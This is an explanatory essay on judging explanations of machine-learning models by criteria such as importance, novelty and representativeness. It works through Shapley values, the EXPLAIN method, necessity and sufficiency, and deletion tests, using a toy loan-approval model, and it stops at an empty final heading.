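# Judging explanations of AI models by importance, novelty and representativeness

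## The three criteria and where they come from

A machine-learning model is a program that makes predictions from patterns in past cases. Banks use such models to decide on loans, and hospitals use them to read scans. Each case that goes into the model, such as a loan applicant, is an instance, and each recorded property of an instance, such as the applicant's income, is a feature. The most accurate models tend to combine their features through a very large number of internal settings, and even the engineers who built the model cannot tell from those settings why it made a particular prediction. Such a model is usually called a black box.

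Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as anything that presents part of a model's reasoning, inner workings or behaviour in terms a person can understand. Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso (2019), in *Machine Learning Interpretability*, trace the idea from the expert systems of the 1970s to neural networks in the 1980s and recommender systems in the 2000s. Interest faded while researchers focused on predictive power, then returned with deep learning. By 2019 there were many methods for producing explanations, but Carvalho and colleagues concluded that there was no consensus on how to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

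Three of the proposed criteria are degree of importance, novelty and representativeness. Degree of importance is whether the explanation shows which of its features or conditions mattered most. Novelty is whether it shows that the instance lies far from the model's training data, not whether the explanation surprises its reader. Representativeness is how many instances the explanation holds for, from a single prediction up to the whole model.

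### One rejected loan applicant

Suppose a bank's model rejects applicants with a low income or high debt and approves everyone else. "Income is low" and "debt is high" are conditions, meaning tests on a feature that can form part of an explanation. Half of all applicants have a low income, half have high debt, and the two are independent, so the applicants fall into four groups of equal size.

| Income | Debt | Share of applicants | Model's prediction |
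|---|---|---|---|
| low | high | 1/4 | reject |
| low | not high | 1/4 | reject |
| not low | high | 1/4 | reject |
| not low | not high | 1/4 | approve |

The applicant who wants an explanation is in the top row. She has a low income and high debt, and the model rejected her.

The bank could give her an attribution, which assigns each feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. She would get two numbers, one for income and one for debt, and since the model treats the two features alike, a sensible method ought to make them equal. Nauta and colleagues went through 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and scores of this kind were the most common type. Many methods obtain them by perturbation: they change or hide feature values and record how the model's output responds. The attraction of perturbation, as Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of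 Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, points out, is that it works on any model, because it needs only inputs and outputs. (Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the orders in which features can come to light, are one well-known attribution.)

A rule explanation would read "if income is low and debt is high, the model rejects". The shorter rule "if income is low, the model rejects" is just as true.

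Or the bank could provide a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the real one. A two-question decision tree would be enough. It would reject applicants with low income, reject the remaining applicants who have high debt, and approve everyone else. This tree copies the loan model perfectly, but only because the loan model is tiny. A surrogate for a large neural network will get some of the network's predictions wrong, and its fidelity is how closely it matches the network.

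Finally, the bank could explain by example. It might show her a typical rejected applicant, or the smallest change to her own application that would have led to approval. In her case both features would have to change, because no approved applicant has either condition. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, lists two further types: explanations that use higher-level concepts, such as a visual pattern in an image, and explanations in ordinary prose.

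Some of these explanations are local because they concern only her prediction. The tree is global because it describes the whole model. A rule that holds for a group of applicants is regional.

In her case, the long rule fails on importance because it joins two conditions with "and" without indicating which mattered more. An attribution does at least give each condition a weight, but it is not obvious what the right weights are. Either condition alone would have been enough for a rejection, so removing just one doesn't change the decision.

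Her case is not novel if the model learned from applicants like those in the table, since a quarter of them resemble her. If her debt were fifty times larger than any in the training data, "debt is high" would still be true and the rule would read the same, but the bank would have no record of how borrowers with such debts turn out. An explanation that does well on novelty would show her or the loan officer that her case is unusual.

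In terms of representativeness, the long rule applies to a quarter of applicants, the short rule to half, and the tree to all of them. Strictly speaking, her two attribution numbers apply only to her.

### Nine properties of an explanation

The three criteria belong to a longer list. Molnar, in *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives nine properties by which to judge an individual explanation and credits them to Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec (2018), in *Perturbation-Based Explanations of Prediction Models*. Carvalho and colleagues took over the same framework in 2019, and between them the survey and the textbook carried it to most of the people who know it. Apart from importance, novelty and representativeness, the list has six members:

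- Accuracy is how well the explanation predicts new cases. It matters most when someone means to use the explanation in place of the model.
- Fidelity is how closely the explanation matches what the model predicts, whether or not the model is right. Molnar regards an explanation with low fidelity as useless for explaining the model.
- Consistency is how similar the explanations are for two different models that learned the same task and make similar predictions.
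- Stability is how similar the explanations are for two similar instances under one model. Methods that rely on random samples can do badly here.
- Comprehensibility is how well people understand the explanation, which depends on the people. Molnar calls it the elephant in the room.
- Certainty is whether the explanation reflects how sure the model is. Two patients may both get a 4% risk of cancer, one from plentiful data and the other from very little.

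Four other properties apply to explanation methods rather than single explanations: the form of explanation a method can produce, how much it relies on the model's internals, how many kinds of model it works for, and how much computation it takes.

The nine properties are not independent. If a model is accurate and an explanation has high fidelity to it, the explanation will be accurate too. Novelty overlaps with certainty, since a model's predictions are usually less certain where it had little training data. But a model may report 99% confidence about an applicant unlike any in its training data, and an explanation that reported this figure would do well on certainty while failing to show that the applicant is unusual.

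For some of the nine properties, more is not always better. Molnar finds consistency "somewhat tricky", because two models can reach the same predictions from different features, and then their explanations should differ. Representativeness is somewhat similar. An applicant who asks why the bank turned her down may be well served by an explanation that applies only to her, whereas a regulator would want one that applies to everyone.

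### Rules from neural networks, and a factory

Parts of the list go back to the 1990s, when researchers tried to turn trained neural networks into sets of readable rules. Diederich describes the goal as explaining how a decision came about or why a result followed. In 1995 Andrews, Diederich and Tickle set out criteria for judging such rules. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, these included accuracy, fidelity, a preference for simple rules, and consistency, which then meant that a method should give equivalent results each time it runs. Their account does not include importance, novelty or representativeness. This makes some sense, because a rule set extracted from a network describes the whole network, so how many cases it covers is hardly in question, and there is no particular instance that could be unfamiliar.

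Importance and novelty appear together in a system for factory inspectors published shortly before the 2018 chapter. Lughofer, Richter and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Explaining Classifier Decisions Linguistically for Stimulating and Improving Operators Labeling Behavior*. A classifier for visual inspection, which sorts items into classes, has to learn from examples that human operators have labelled. Operators differ in experience and have better and worse days, so their labels are inconsistent and the classes overlap. The team thought operators might label more consistently if they could see why the current classifier would decide as it does.

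Each explanation showed operators four things: the reasons for the decision, how uncertain the classifier was and which other classes it might have chosen, how novel the current sample was, and how strongly each input feature had affected the decision. The reasons were fuzzy rules, whose conditions can hold to a degree (a debt can be "rather high").

Lughofer and colleagues also used the importance levels to shorten the rules, keeping at most three or four conditions so that operators could read them. Importance is therefore worth measuring even if nobody looks at the numbers. Any explanation of a model with many features has to leave most of them out, and without a ranking there is no principled way to choose which.

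The team built all this into the screen on which operators did their labelling and tested it with six of them. *Advanced Linguistic Explanations of Classifier Decisions for Operators' Annotation Support* (Lughofer, Richter and colleagues, 2016), the conference version of the work, puts the chance that an operator's labelling improved significantly at about 80% with the full explanations, against 10% when the operator saw only the classifier's responses. The gap is large, but the sample is small, and the four parts were tested as a package, so the comparison doesn't show whether the novelty reading or the importance levels contributed anything beyond the rules. The improvement might also reflect deference, since operators who simply defer to a persuasive machine will also become more consistent with one another. Operators who saw only the classifier's responses could defer to it too, which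 is evidence against the simplest version of this worry, but an explanation can make people more deferential than a bare answer does.

The rule-extraction criteria date from 1995, the inspection system from 2016 and 2017, and the list of nine from 2018. This order alone does not show that Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec took novelty or importance from the inspection work.

### No answer key

A bank can check how well a model predicts loan repayment by waiting to see who repays. It cannot check an explanation of the model this way, because its records do not include the model's reasons. Molnar says that real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations, and that the most one can do is produce something like it by simulation.

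Two things are missing. The first is the truth about the world, such as what really causes people to default. Robnik-Šikonja observes that such relationships are hidden except in artificial domains, where someone has set every relation and probability in advance. He concludes that in practice only the model's own prediction process is worth explaining. An explanation can then be right when the prediction is wrong, or the other way round, although he adds that in experiments better models have tended to allow better explanations. The second is the truth about the model. To check an explanation against the model's actual reasoning, the bank would already need to know that reasoning, in which case it wouldn't need the explanation.

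A common way to judge an explanation is to ask people whether it looks right. In one study that Robnik-Šikonja describes, oncologists reviewed explanations of predictions about the return of breast cancer, found them useful and agreed with the contributions the method had assigned to each feature. Their agreement is reassuring about the model but much weaker evidence about the explanations, because the doctors compared them with their own medical knowledge. If a model relies on something silly, a correct explanation will look silly, and a method that always produced sensible-looking explanations would hide the fault. Nauta and colleagues cite a case from image recognition in which heat maps meant to show which parts of an image a model had used could closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a routine that traces outlines without using the model. Still, a third of the papers in their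 survey supported their method only with hand-picked examples, and only a fifth reported a test with users.

Researchers who want something firmer often build a data set with known answers. Dembinsky and colleagues found this approach, in which they include comparison with human annotations, in 119 references, more than any other. But for the importance criterion, even a perfectly known model may not be enough. The loan model's whole logic fits in one sentence, yet people can still disagree over whether income, debt, both or neither mattered most for the applicant in the top row, because they lack a definition of "mattered" and more data can't supply one.

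Molnar says it is unclear how to measure all nine properties correctly, and he considers working out formulas for them an open task. He also borrows a scheme from Doshi-Velez and Kim that sorts evaluations by who does the judging: experts on their real task, laypeople on a simplified task, or nobody, with a computed score used instead of human judgement. The inspection study used experts. Molnar treats the nine properties as candidates for computed scores, so the lack of agreed formulas is a problem.

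### What later frameworks kept

Nauta and colleagues proposed their own list of twelve, the Co-12 properties. Six concern the content of an explanation: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity (how complicated the features in the explanation are). Three concern its presentation (compactness, composition and confidence), and three concern the user (context, coherence and controllability). Several of the older nine properties reappear under new names. Correctness is close to fidelity, continuity to stability, and confidence to certainty. The twelve do not include importance, novelty or representativeness.

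The largest recent framework is VXAI, short for the evaluation of explainable AI. Dembinsky and colleagues considered 1,459 papers, read 866 in full, and kept the 362 that proposed a new measure of explanation quality or a variant of one. They included only measures that a computer can score without human judges, sorted them into 41 groups, and matched the groups to seven things one might want from an explanation method. Explanations should be short (parsimony), fit human expectations (plausibility), and reflect the model's true reasoning (fidelity). Similar cases should get similar explanations (continuity), and the same case should get the same explanation every time (consistency). The other two criteria are coverage and efficiency, which means that the method runs fast and on many models.

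In VXAI, coverage means that a method provides an explanation for every case, which is different from representativeness. Dembinsky and colleagues deliberately replaced representativeness with coverage because they found the older criterion's definition vague and too focused on the contrast between local and global methods. If a method gives each loan applicant an explanation that fits only her, its coverage is complete, but each explanation is as unrepresentative as it can be. (In work on rule explanations, "coverage" usually means the share of instances that satisfy a rule's conditions, which is much closer to representativeness.) Only two of the 41 groups measure coverage in the VXAI sense. The reviewers think this is probably because it is easy to check, since one only has to see whether an explanation exists. That reason doesn't apply to the question they set aside, which is how many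 cases a given explanation applies to.

Importance has no entry of its own. Dembinsky and colleagues do mention it when they describe the 2018 list, and seem to have folded it into parsimony, on the grounds that a short explanation keeps to the relevant parts. But the rule about low income and high debt is short and still doesn't show which condition counted for more. Fidelity partly covers importance, because an attribution that ranks the wrong feature first misrepresents the model. Many of the measures assess fidelity, with 18 of the 41 groups addressing it directly and three more in part. A fidelity score can penalise a wrong ranking, but it has no obvious way to penalise a rule that gives no ranking at all.

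They excluded novelty on purpose. In their view, whether an instance lies outside the training data is useful context that may accompany an explanation, but it has no bearing on the quality of the explanation itself. They treat certainty the same way. This view has some merit, because "Debt is high" describes the loan model's behaviour equally well whether the debt is ordinary or fifty times the largest on record, and a separate warning could alert the user to the unusual case. But the exclusion works only if someone adds that warning, and a method without one loses no marks under a framework that leaves novelty out. Lughofer and colleagues, whose operators had to act on what they read, counted the degree of novelty as part of the explanation. Much of the disagreement is about whether "explanation" means the statement about the model or everything the person gets to see.

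## What it means for one condition to matter most

Suppose the applicant with a low income and high debt asks which of the two mattered most to her rejection. She could have any of four questions in mind:

- How much would the prediction change if the model did not know about the condition?
- Is the condition necessary, so that without it the model would have approved her?
- Is it sufficient, so that it would have led to a rejection whatever else was in her application?
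- What is its fair share of the result?

In her case the prediction would not change, neither condition is necessary, each is sufficient, and each gets 1/8 on the usual definition of a fair share. All four answers rank the two conditions equally, but they range from making both look worthless to making each look decisive. With a less symmetrical model or applicant, the four questions can also produce different rankings. Readers usually see an attribution as a row of numbers, with no indication of which question was asked.

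### Hiding one feature at a time

Robnik-Šikonja describes two attribution methods from his research group in Ljubljana, EXPLAIN and IME. EXPLAIN takes up the question of how much the prediction changes. It compares the model's prediction for the instance with its prediction when one feature is unknown:

score of feature i = p(y | x) − p(y | x without i)

Here x is the instance, y is the outcome to explain, and p is the probability the model gives to that outcome. A large difference means the feature is important. A positive score means the feature's value counts towards the outcome, and a negative score means it counts against it.

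EXPLAIN has to simulate not knowing a feature. It puts each possible value of the feature into the instance in turn, collects the model's predictions, and averages them, giving more weight to common values:

p(y | x without i) ≈ sum over all values a of p(feature i = a) × p(y | x with feature i set to a)

For a number such as debt in euros, EXPLAIN splits the range into intervals and uses the midpoint of each as the replacement. (A poor choice of replacement values can distort the scores, but in the loan example every combination of values is realistic.)

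If we hide the applicant's income and leave her debt as it is, half of the replacement values are "low" and half are "not low". Her debt is high, so the model rejects her either way. The prediction without her income is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1, so the score for income is 1 − 1 = 0. The same calculation gives 0 for debt. EXPLAIN therefore gives no weight to income or debt, the only two things that could have caused the rejection. A variant of the method replaces the difference with another measure of change, such as information gain, but this doesn't help because the prediction doesn't change.

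EXPLAIN can identify the features that matter even when they work only in combination, as an example from Robnik-Šikonja shows. Three yes/no features determine the class by parity, also known as exclusive or (XOR): the class is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. No single feature gives any information about the class on its own. A fourth feature has no effect. The instance has the values 1, 0 and 1 for the three features that matter, so the class is 0, and a perfect model gives that class a probability of 1. If any one of the three is hidden, the other two don't determine the parity, and the probability drops to 0.5. Each of the three therefore scores 0.5, and the fourth feature scores 0.

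The two cases differ because low income and high debt can substitute for each other, while the parity features cannot. EXPLAIN has trouble with redundancy, and "or" is a form of redundancy. Redundancy is common in real data. For example, a bank that records income, job title and postcode has recorded much the same information several times.

EXPLAIN's scores also aren't shares of the total change in probability. In the parity example, they add up to 1.5, but the probability of the predicted class rose by only 0.5, from 0.5 with nothing known to 1 with everything known.

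### A fair share over all subsets

*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) argues against hiding one feature at a time, using a simpler version of the loan applicant's case. The result of "1 OR 1" is 1, and it is still 1 if either input is hidden. Hiding one input at a time therefore makes both seem irrelevant, which is wrong. The paper's alternative, IME, hides every possible subset of the features.

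For each subset S of the features, IME computes v(S), the average prediction when only the features in S are known. Game theorists call v the characteristic function. The model rejects three applicants in four, so the probability of rejection is 3/4 when nothing is known about the applicant. It rises to 1 when her income, her debt, or both are known. Together, the two features raise the probability by 1/4, which IME divides between them.

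Štrumbelj and Kononenko do this using interactions. Income alone raises the probability by 1/4, and so does debt alone. Their separate effects add up to 1/2, but together they raise the probability by only 1/4, so the interaction between them is −1/4. Štrumbelj and Kononenko split the interaction equally between the two features because neither could produce it alone. Each feature's share is therefore 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

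They prove that this procedure always yields the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the worth of a game among its players. The usual formula is:

φ(i) = sum over all subsets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The fraction in the first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i, where n is the total number of features and |S| is the number in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds when the features in S are already known. The applicant has two features, so there are two possible orders. If her income is known first, it raises the probability from 3/4 to 1, and her debt adds nothing. If her debt is known first, it raises the probability from 3/4 to 1, and her income adds nothing. Income and debt therefore each get (1/4 + 0)/2 = 1/8.

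The division is "fair" in the sense that it satisfies four axioms. The scores must add up to the total change in the prediction. Two features that add the same amount to every subset must get equal scores. A feature that adds nothing to any subset must get 0. If two games are added together, each feature's score must be the sum of its scores in the two games. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. This is a strong result about how to divide a total once v is given, but it doesn't establish that v was the right thing to divide.

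In the parity example, the probability stays at 0.5 until all three relevant features are known, so whichever comes last gets the whole 0.5. Each feature is last in a third of the orders, so its score is 1/6. The ranking is the same as under EXPLAIN, but the scores now add up to 0.5.

The disadvantage of IME is the amount of computation it needs. A set of 20 features has more than a million subsets, and each additional feature doubles that number, so in practice IME estimates the scores from a random sample of feature orders. SHAP, the most widely used software for attributions, also approximates Shapley values.

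The two methods can also give conflicting results for other applicants. The table gives the scores for the outcome each applicant received, calculated the same way.

| Applicant | Outcome | EXPLAIN: income | EXPLAIN: debt | Shapley: income | Shapley: debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low income, high debt | reject | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| low income, ordinary debt | reject | 1/2 | 0 | 3/8 | −1/8 |
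| income not low, ordinary debt | approve | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

In the middle row, the applicant's debt makes no difference once we know that his income is low, so EXPLAIN gives it 0. But if we learn his debt first, the probability of rejection falls from 3/4 to 1/2. The Shapley value averages the change in probability over both orders and comes to −1/8, meaning that his ordinary debt counted in his favour.

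### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Neither method reports directly whether a condition was necessary or sufficient. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, argue that these are the building blocks of every successful explanation, and they define a probability for each:

- The probability of sufficiency is the share of cases with the outcome among those where the condition holds, P(y | c).
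- The probability of necessity is the share of cases where the condition holds among those with the outcome, P(c | y).

The probability of sufficiency for low income is 1, because the model rejects everyone with a low income. Its probability of necessity is 2/3, because two of the three rejected groups have a low income. "Low income and high debt" has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 1/3. For "low income or high debt", both are 1.

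The 2/3 describes rejected applicants in general, so it doesn't conflict with the fact that low income was not necessary for this applicant's rejection. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in his work on causation, defines necessity differently, as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the condition, given that both occurred. Half of the rejected applicants with a low income also have high debt and would have been rejected anyway, so this probability is 1/2 (assuming that a change in income leaves debt as it was). For the applicant herself, whose debt we know to be high, it is 0. Low income is therefore necessary to a degree of 2/3, 1/2 or 0, depending on whether the question is about everyone the bank rejected, about rejected people with low incomes, or about this applicant, which is presumably what she was asking.

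Watson and colleagues also show that the function v(S) used to compute Shapley values is a probability of sufficiency, meaning how likely the outcome is when the features in S keep their actual values and the rest vary. A Shapley value is therefore the average amount by which a feature increases sufficiency. This explains why the applicant's two conditions get positive scores although neither was necessary. EXPLAIN gives them 0 because it measures something closer to necessity, in the sense of whether the outcome would change if that condition alone were different.

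They see the averaging as a weakness because it mixes the few subsets that explain the outcome with many that don't. Their method, LENS, looks for the smallest sets of conditions whose sufficiency reaches a chosen threshold, and reports what share of the outcome those sets cover together. With a threshold of 0.9 and the applicant's own conditions as candidates, it would return two explanations, "income is low" and "debt is high". Each has a sufficiency of 1, and their joint necessity is 1, which means that either would have been enough and nobody gets rejected for any other reason. This is arguably a better answer than two scores of 1/8, which could also describe two conditions that only worked together.

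LENS has to check every subset of features, so it does not scale to images or long texts unless someone first groups the raw features into a few larger ones. Its results also depend on the background against which it tests sufficiency. In one of the paper's tests, a model that classifies film reviews rated the text "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. When every word was replaced by a placeholder, restoring either "choose" or "even" alone was enough to produce a negative rating. But in the original text, replacing only "even" turned the rating positive, although "choose" was still there. So "choose" was sufficient against the blank background but not against the original text. This cannot happen in the loan model, where a low income leads to rejection against any background.

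The features that preserve a prediction when kept may not be the ones that change it when removed, so one might want a method that looks for both. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) proposes such a method, with an adjustable trade-off between sufficiency and necessity, and finds that adjusting it uncovers important sets of features that a search for either one alone would miss. The mathematics doesn't determine how much weight each should get, so someone still has to decide.

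### Ranking the conditions of a rule

A plain rule, such as the long rule about low income and high debt, does not rank its conditions. One way to rank them is to drop each condition in turn and measure how much precision the rule loses. The precision of a rule is the share of the instances it covers for which the model gives the stated prediction. Watson and colleagues show that, for rules produced by the popular Anchors method, precision equals the probability of sufficiency, so a loss of precision is a loss of sufficiency.

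The long rule has a precision of 1, and removing either "debt is high" or "income is low" alone leaves it at 1. Precision falls to 3/4, the share of all applicants whom the model rejects, only when both conditions are removed. Both conditions therefore score 0, and the ranking has the same limitation as EXPLAIN.

Now suppose the applicant is under 30, that age is independent of income and debt, and that the model ignores it. "If income is low and age is under 30, the model rejects" is another true rule about her. Dropping the age condition leaves precision at 1, while dropping the income condition lowers it to 3/4, so income is correctly ranked above age. But the score for low income has risen from 0 to 1/4, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed, because the rule no longer includes "debt is high", which kept precision at 1 when low income was dropped. Loss of precision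 measures what a condition adds to a particular rule. This is useful for shortening the rule but may be a poor guide to what the condition did in the model. Averaging the losses over every order of dropping the conditions accounts for the redundancy, and for the long rule it gives 1/8 each, as IME does.

The score also depends on how common each condition is. In the approval rule, "if income is not low and debt is not high, the model approves", dropping either condition lowers precision from 1 to 1/2 with the original figures. If only one applicant in ten had high debt, dropping the debt condition would lower precision to just 9/10, but dropping the income condition would still lower it to 1/2. Income would then rank far above debt, even though approval requires both. This ranking might suit an analyst who wants to know what separates successful applicants from the rest, but it is misleading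 for someone who wants to know how the model works.

The alternative is to compute an attribution and give each condition the score of its feature. The factory inspection system did something like this when it used importance levels to cut its rules to three or four conditions. This is convenient, but the score is computed for the feature's exact value, while a condition such as "debt is over €10,000" covers a wide range of values. And if a rule contains both "age is over 25" and "age is under 40", we can't tell from a single score for age which condition mattered more.

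### The objection from logic

The criticisms so far concern what Shapley values leave out. Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang have made a more serious charge, namely that Shapley values can get importance wrong even when someone computes them exactly. They first set it out in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), and there is a compact version in Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. The argument goes roughly as follows:

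1. Some sets of features guarantee a prediction. As long as they keep their values, the model's output stays the same, whatever happens to the other features.
2. A set that guarantees the prediction, and would stop doing so if it lost any member, is an "abductive explanation". It amounts to an if-then rule with no exceptions and no superfluous conditions.
3. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. Otherwise it is irrelevant.
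4. An irrelevant feature should get an importance of zero, and should certainly never rank above a relevant one.
5. Exact Shapley values sometimes give irrelevant features a score other than zero, and sometimes rank them above relevant features.
6. Therefore Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter.

The original applicant raises no difficulty. Her abductive explanations are "income is low" and "debt is high", so both features are relevant, and they have equal Shapley values. (The long rule is not an abductive explanation, since either condition could go.)

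Marques-Silva and Huang show by calculation that exact Shapley values sometimes misrank features in this sense. Their example is a model with four yes/no features that outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. In the instance being explained, every feature is 0, so the output is 0. Features 2, 3 and 4 guarantee this output, because if all three are 0, the output is 0 whatever feature 1 is. All three are needed, and no other minimal set guarantees the output, so feature 1 is irrelevant. Yet feature 1 has the Shapley value with the largest magnitude, 0.1719, while features 2, 3 and 4 get −0.1198 each.

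They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. For at least one instance, an irrelevant feature got a non-zero score in 99.67% of the functions, outranked a relevant one in 61.72%, and ranked first in 1.9%. These figures overstate the problem, because a function counts even if only one of its 16 instances is affected. Counted by instance, the shares are about 75%, 10% and 0.2%. Most of these functions are also very unlike what a model would learn from real data. A later paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of variables. The problem is therefore not limited to tiny models, but the proof doesn't show how common it is in practice.

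The central claim is that irrelevant features should get no importance. Marques-Silva defends this claim in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) on the grounds that no method of selecting features could pick such a feature. He and Huang add that an irrelevant feature can take any value without affecting the prediction, as long as the features in an abductive explanation stay fixed. They also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a contribution of 0.

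But "no influence" is ambiguous. The axiom behind that promise covers features that add nothing to any subset, and feature 1 does add something to some subsets. The output can only be 1 if feature 1 is 0, so learning that feature 1 is 0 doubles the average output, from 3/16 to 3/8. The loan applicant with a low income and ordinary debt is a milder case. His only abductive explanation is "income is low", so his debt is irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is −1/8. That value is misleading if he wants to know what fixed the decision, because his debt played no part in it. But it is a reasonable answer if the bank wants to know what each fact about him suggests when other facts are still unknown. Marques-Silva and Huang reject the suggestion that the sign of a score could justify it, since feature 1 neither sets the output to 0 nor plays a role in changing it. That is true, but it defeats the suggestion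 only if setting and changing the output are the only kinds of importance.

This defence works less well against an example in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024). The model predicts a number from two yes/no features. If feature 1 is 1, the prediction is 1. If feature 1 is 0, the prediction is 3/2 when feature 2 is 1 and −1/2 when feature 2 is 0. In the instance being explained, both features are 1, so the prediction is 1, and feature 1 alone guarantees it. The average prediction is 3/4 with nothing known, 1 with only feature 1 known, and 5/4 with only feature 2 known. Learning feature 1 first therefore raises the average by 1/4, and learning it second lowers the average by 1/4. These effects cancel out, so feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0, while feature 2, which is irrelevant here, gets 1/4. A reader who sees the zero will assume that feature 1 did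 nothing, when it had two opposite effects. EXPLAIN happens to do better here, because hiding feature 1 moves the prediction from 1 to 5/4 and hiding feature 2 leaves it at 1.

### Changing the function being scored

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that, even if these are toy models, the counterexamples are numerous enough to shift the burden of proof, so anyone who trusts Shapley values should identify the families of models for which they are provably safe. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) extends the criticism beyond yes/no features to models whose inputs and outputs vary continuously, with an example in which the relevant feature again scores 0 and the irrelevant one 1/2. There is still little evidence about how often the problem affects large trained models, partly because exact Shapley values require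 too much computation for models of that size.

A more constructive reply came from the same group. In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang had called the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". By 2024 Létoffé and colleagues were arguing that the formula was fine and that the fault lay in v, the average prediction that it divides up. *The Explanation Game* (2025) likewise attributes the flaws solely to the choice of this function. (Other researchers kept the abductive explanations and replaced the Shapley formula with different measures from the study of voting power.)

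The smallest fix is to replace the average prediction with the probability that the prediction stays the same. This removes the odd effects of averaging numbers such as 3/2 and −1/2, and on six small decision trees it eliminated every case in which an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one. But when a model outputs only yes or no, v already measures roughly this probability, so the applicant's ordinary debt would still get a score of −1/8.

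The more thorough repair sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 if they don't. With this function, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. For the applicant with ordinary debt, income scores 1 and debt scores 0. In the four-feature example, feature 1 scores 0 and the other three score 1/3 each. Anyone who accepts that irrelevant features should have no importance has good reason to prefer these scores.

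The corrected scores cannot distinguish "either was enough" from "both were needed", whereas EXPLAIN and the ordinary Shapley values can. The original applicant gets 1/2 for each condition because whichever becomes known first guarantees her rejection. An approved applicant also gets 1/2 for each, because her approval is guaranteed only once both are known. Létoffé and colleagues prove that scoring sets of features by their power to guarantee the prediction always gives the same results as scoring them by their power to change it. The corrected scores also treat a guarantee as all or nothing, so a condition that made rejection 99% likely would count for no more on its own than one that had no effect.

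The corrected scores are also hard to compute. For some kinds of model, fast algorithms exist for ordinary Shapley values, but computing the corrected scores is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast as the model grows. A tool called nuSHAP avoids this problem for complex models by checking the guarantee only against a sample of instances, but this can easily produce a false guarantee. For example, if the sample records incomes to the nearest euro, the applicant may be the only person in it with exactly her income. Her income then appears to guarantee the prediction only because the sample contains nobody else with that income to test it against.

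Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 data sets and found "essentially no correlation". However, the average overlap, where 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small data set about irises. Even a complete lack of overlap wouldn't show which ranking was wrong, because the two tools divide up different quantities.

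## Testing whether an explanation ranks conditions correctly

When two tools rank the same features differently, as SHAP and nuSHAP did, researchers need a way to decide which ranking to believe. Most tests of a ranking are based on the idea that removing an important feature should change the model's output. They differ in what replaces the feature, whether the model is retrained, and how the change is scored. These choices imply different definitions of importance, so a ranking can pass one test and fail another even when the calculations are correct.

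### Deleting and inserting features

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed the deletion and insertion tests for image classifiers in *RISE* (2018). The deletion test has three steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their claimed importance.
2. Remove them in that order, most important first, and record the model's probability for the original class as they disappear.
3. Plot the probabilities and measure the area under the curve.

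If the ranking is good, the probability drops early and the area under the probability curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the real pixels in the same order, so a good ranking produces a large area.

The loan applicant with a low income and high debt now has another feature, her age, which the model ignores. We delete a feature by treating it as unknown, as in the Shapley calculation, so the probability of rejection stays at 1 until both her income and her debt are deleted.

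| Claimed order | Probabilities during deletion | Area (lower is better) | Probabilities during insertion | Area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, age | 1, 1, 3/4, 3/4 | 0.875 | 3/4, 1, 1, 1 | 0.958 |
| income, age, debt | 1, 1, 1, 3/4 | 0.958 | 3/4, 1, 1, 1 | 0.958 |
| age, income, debt | 1, 1, 1, 3/4 | 0.958 | 3/4, 3/4, 1, 1 | 0.875 |

The first order is correct because age, the irrelevant feature, should come last. Deletion ranks this order best but scores the other two equally, although putting age first is surely a worse mistake than putting it second. Insertion ranks the order with age first as the worst but scores the other two equally. Redundancy is again the reason, since the deletion curve doesn't change until both conditions are removed, and the insertion curve stops changing once one is added.

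Both tests also assume that the replacement value really stands for the absence of the feature. According to *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), the original version replaced pixels with a plain default, such as black or the average of many images. For the loan model, a default applicant with an ordinary income and ordinary debt would bring the probability down to 0 instead of 3/4, and the best deletion area would be 0.5. If the default applicant happened to have a low income and high debt, deletion would change nothing and every ranking would get the same score. (Inputs with deleted parts may also be unlike anything the model was trained on, which is a separate problem.)

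On images, the two tests favour different kinds of heat map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that deletion favours maps that pick out a small, sharp region, because the probability then falls quickly, while insertion favours more spread-out maps, which add useful secondary detail to the blank image. RISE did best on insertion, and the paper's own method did best on deletion. The paper argues that deletion is the better test because it stays closer to the original image. This argument is reasonable, but it is less convincing because it favours the paper's own method.

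### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

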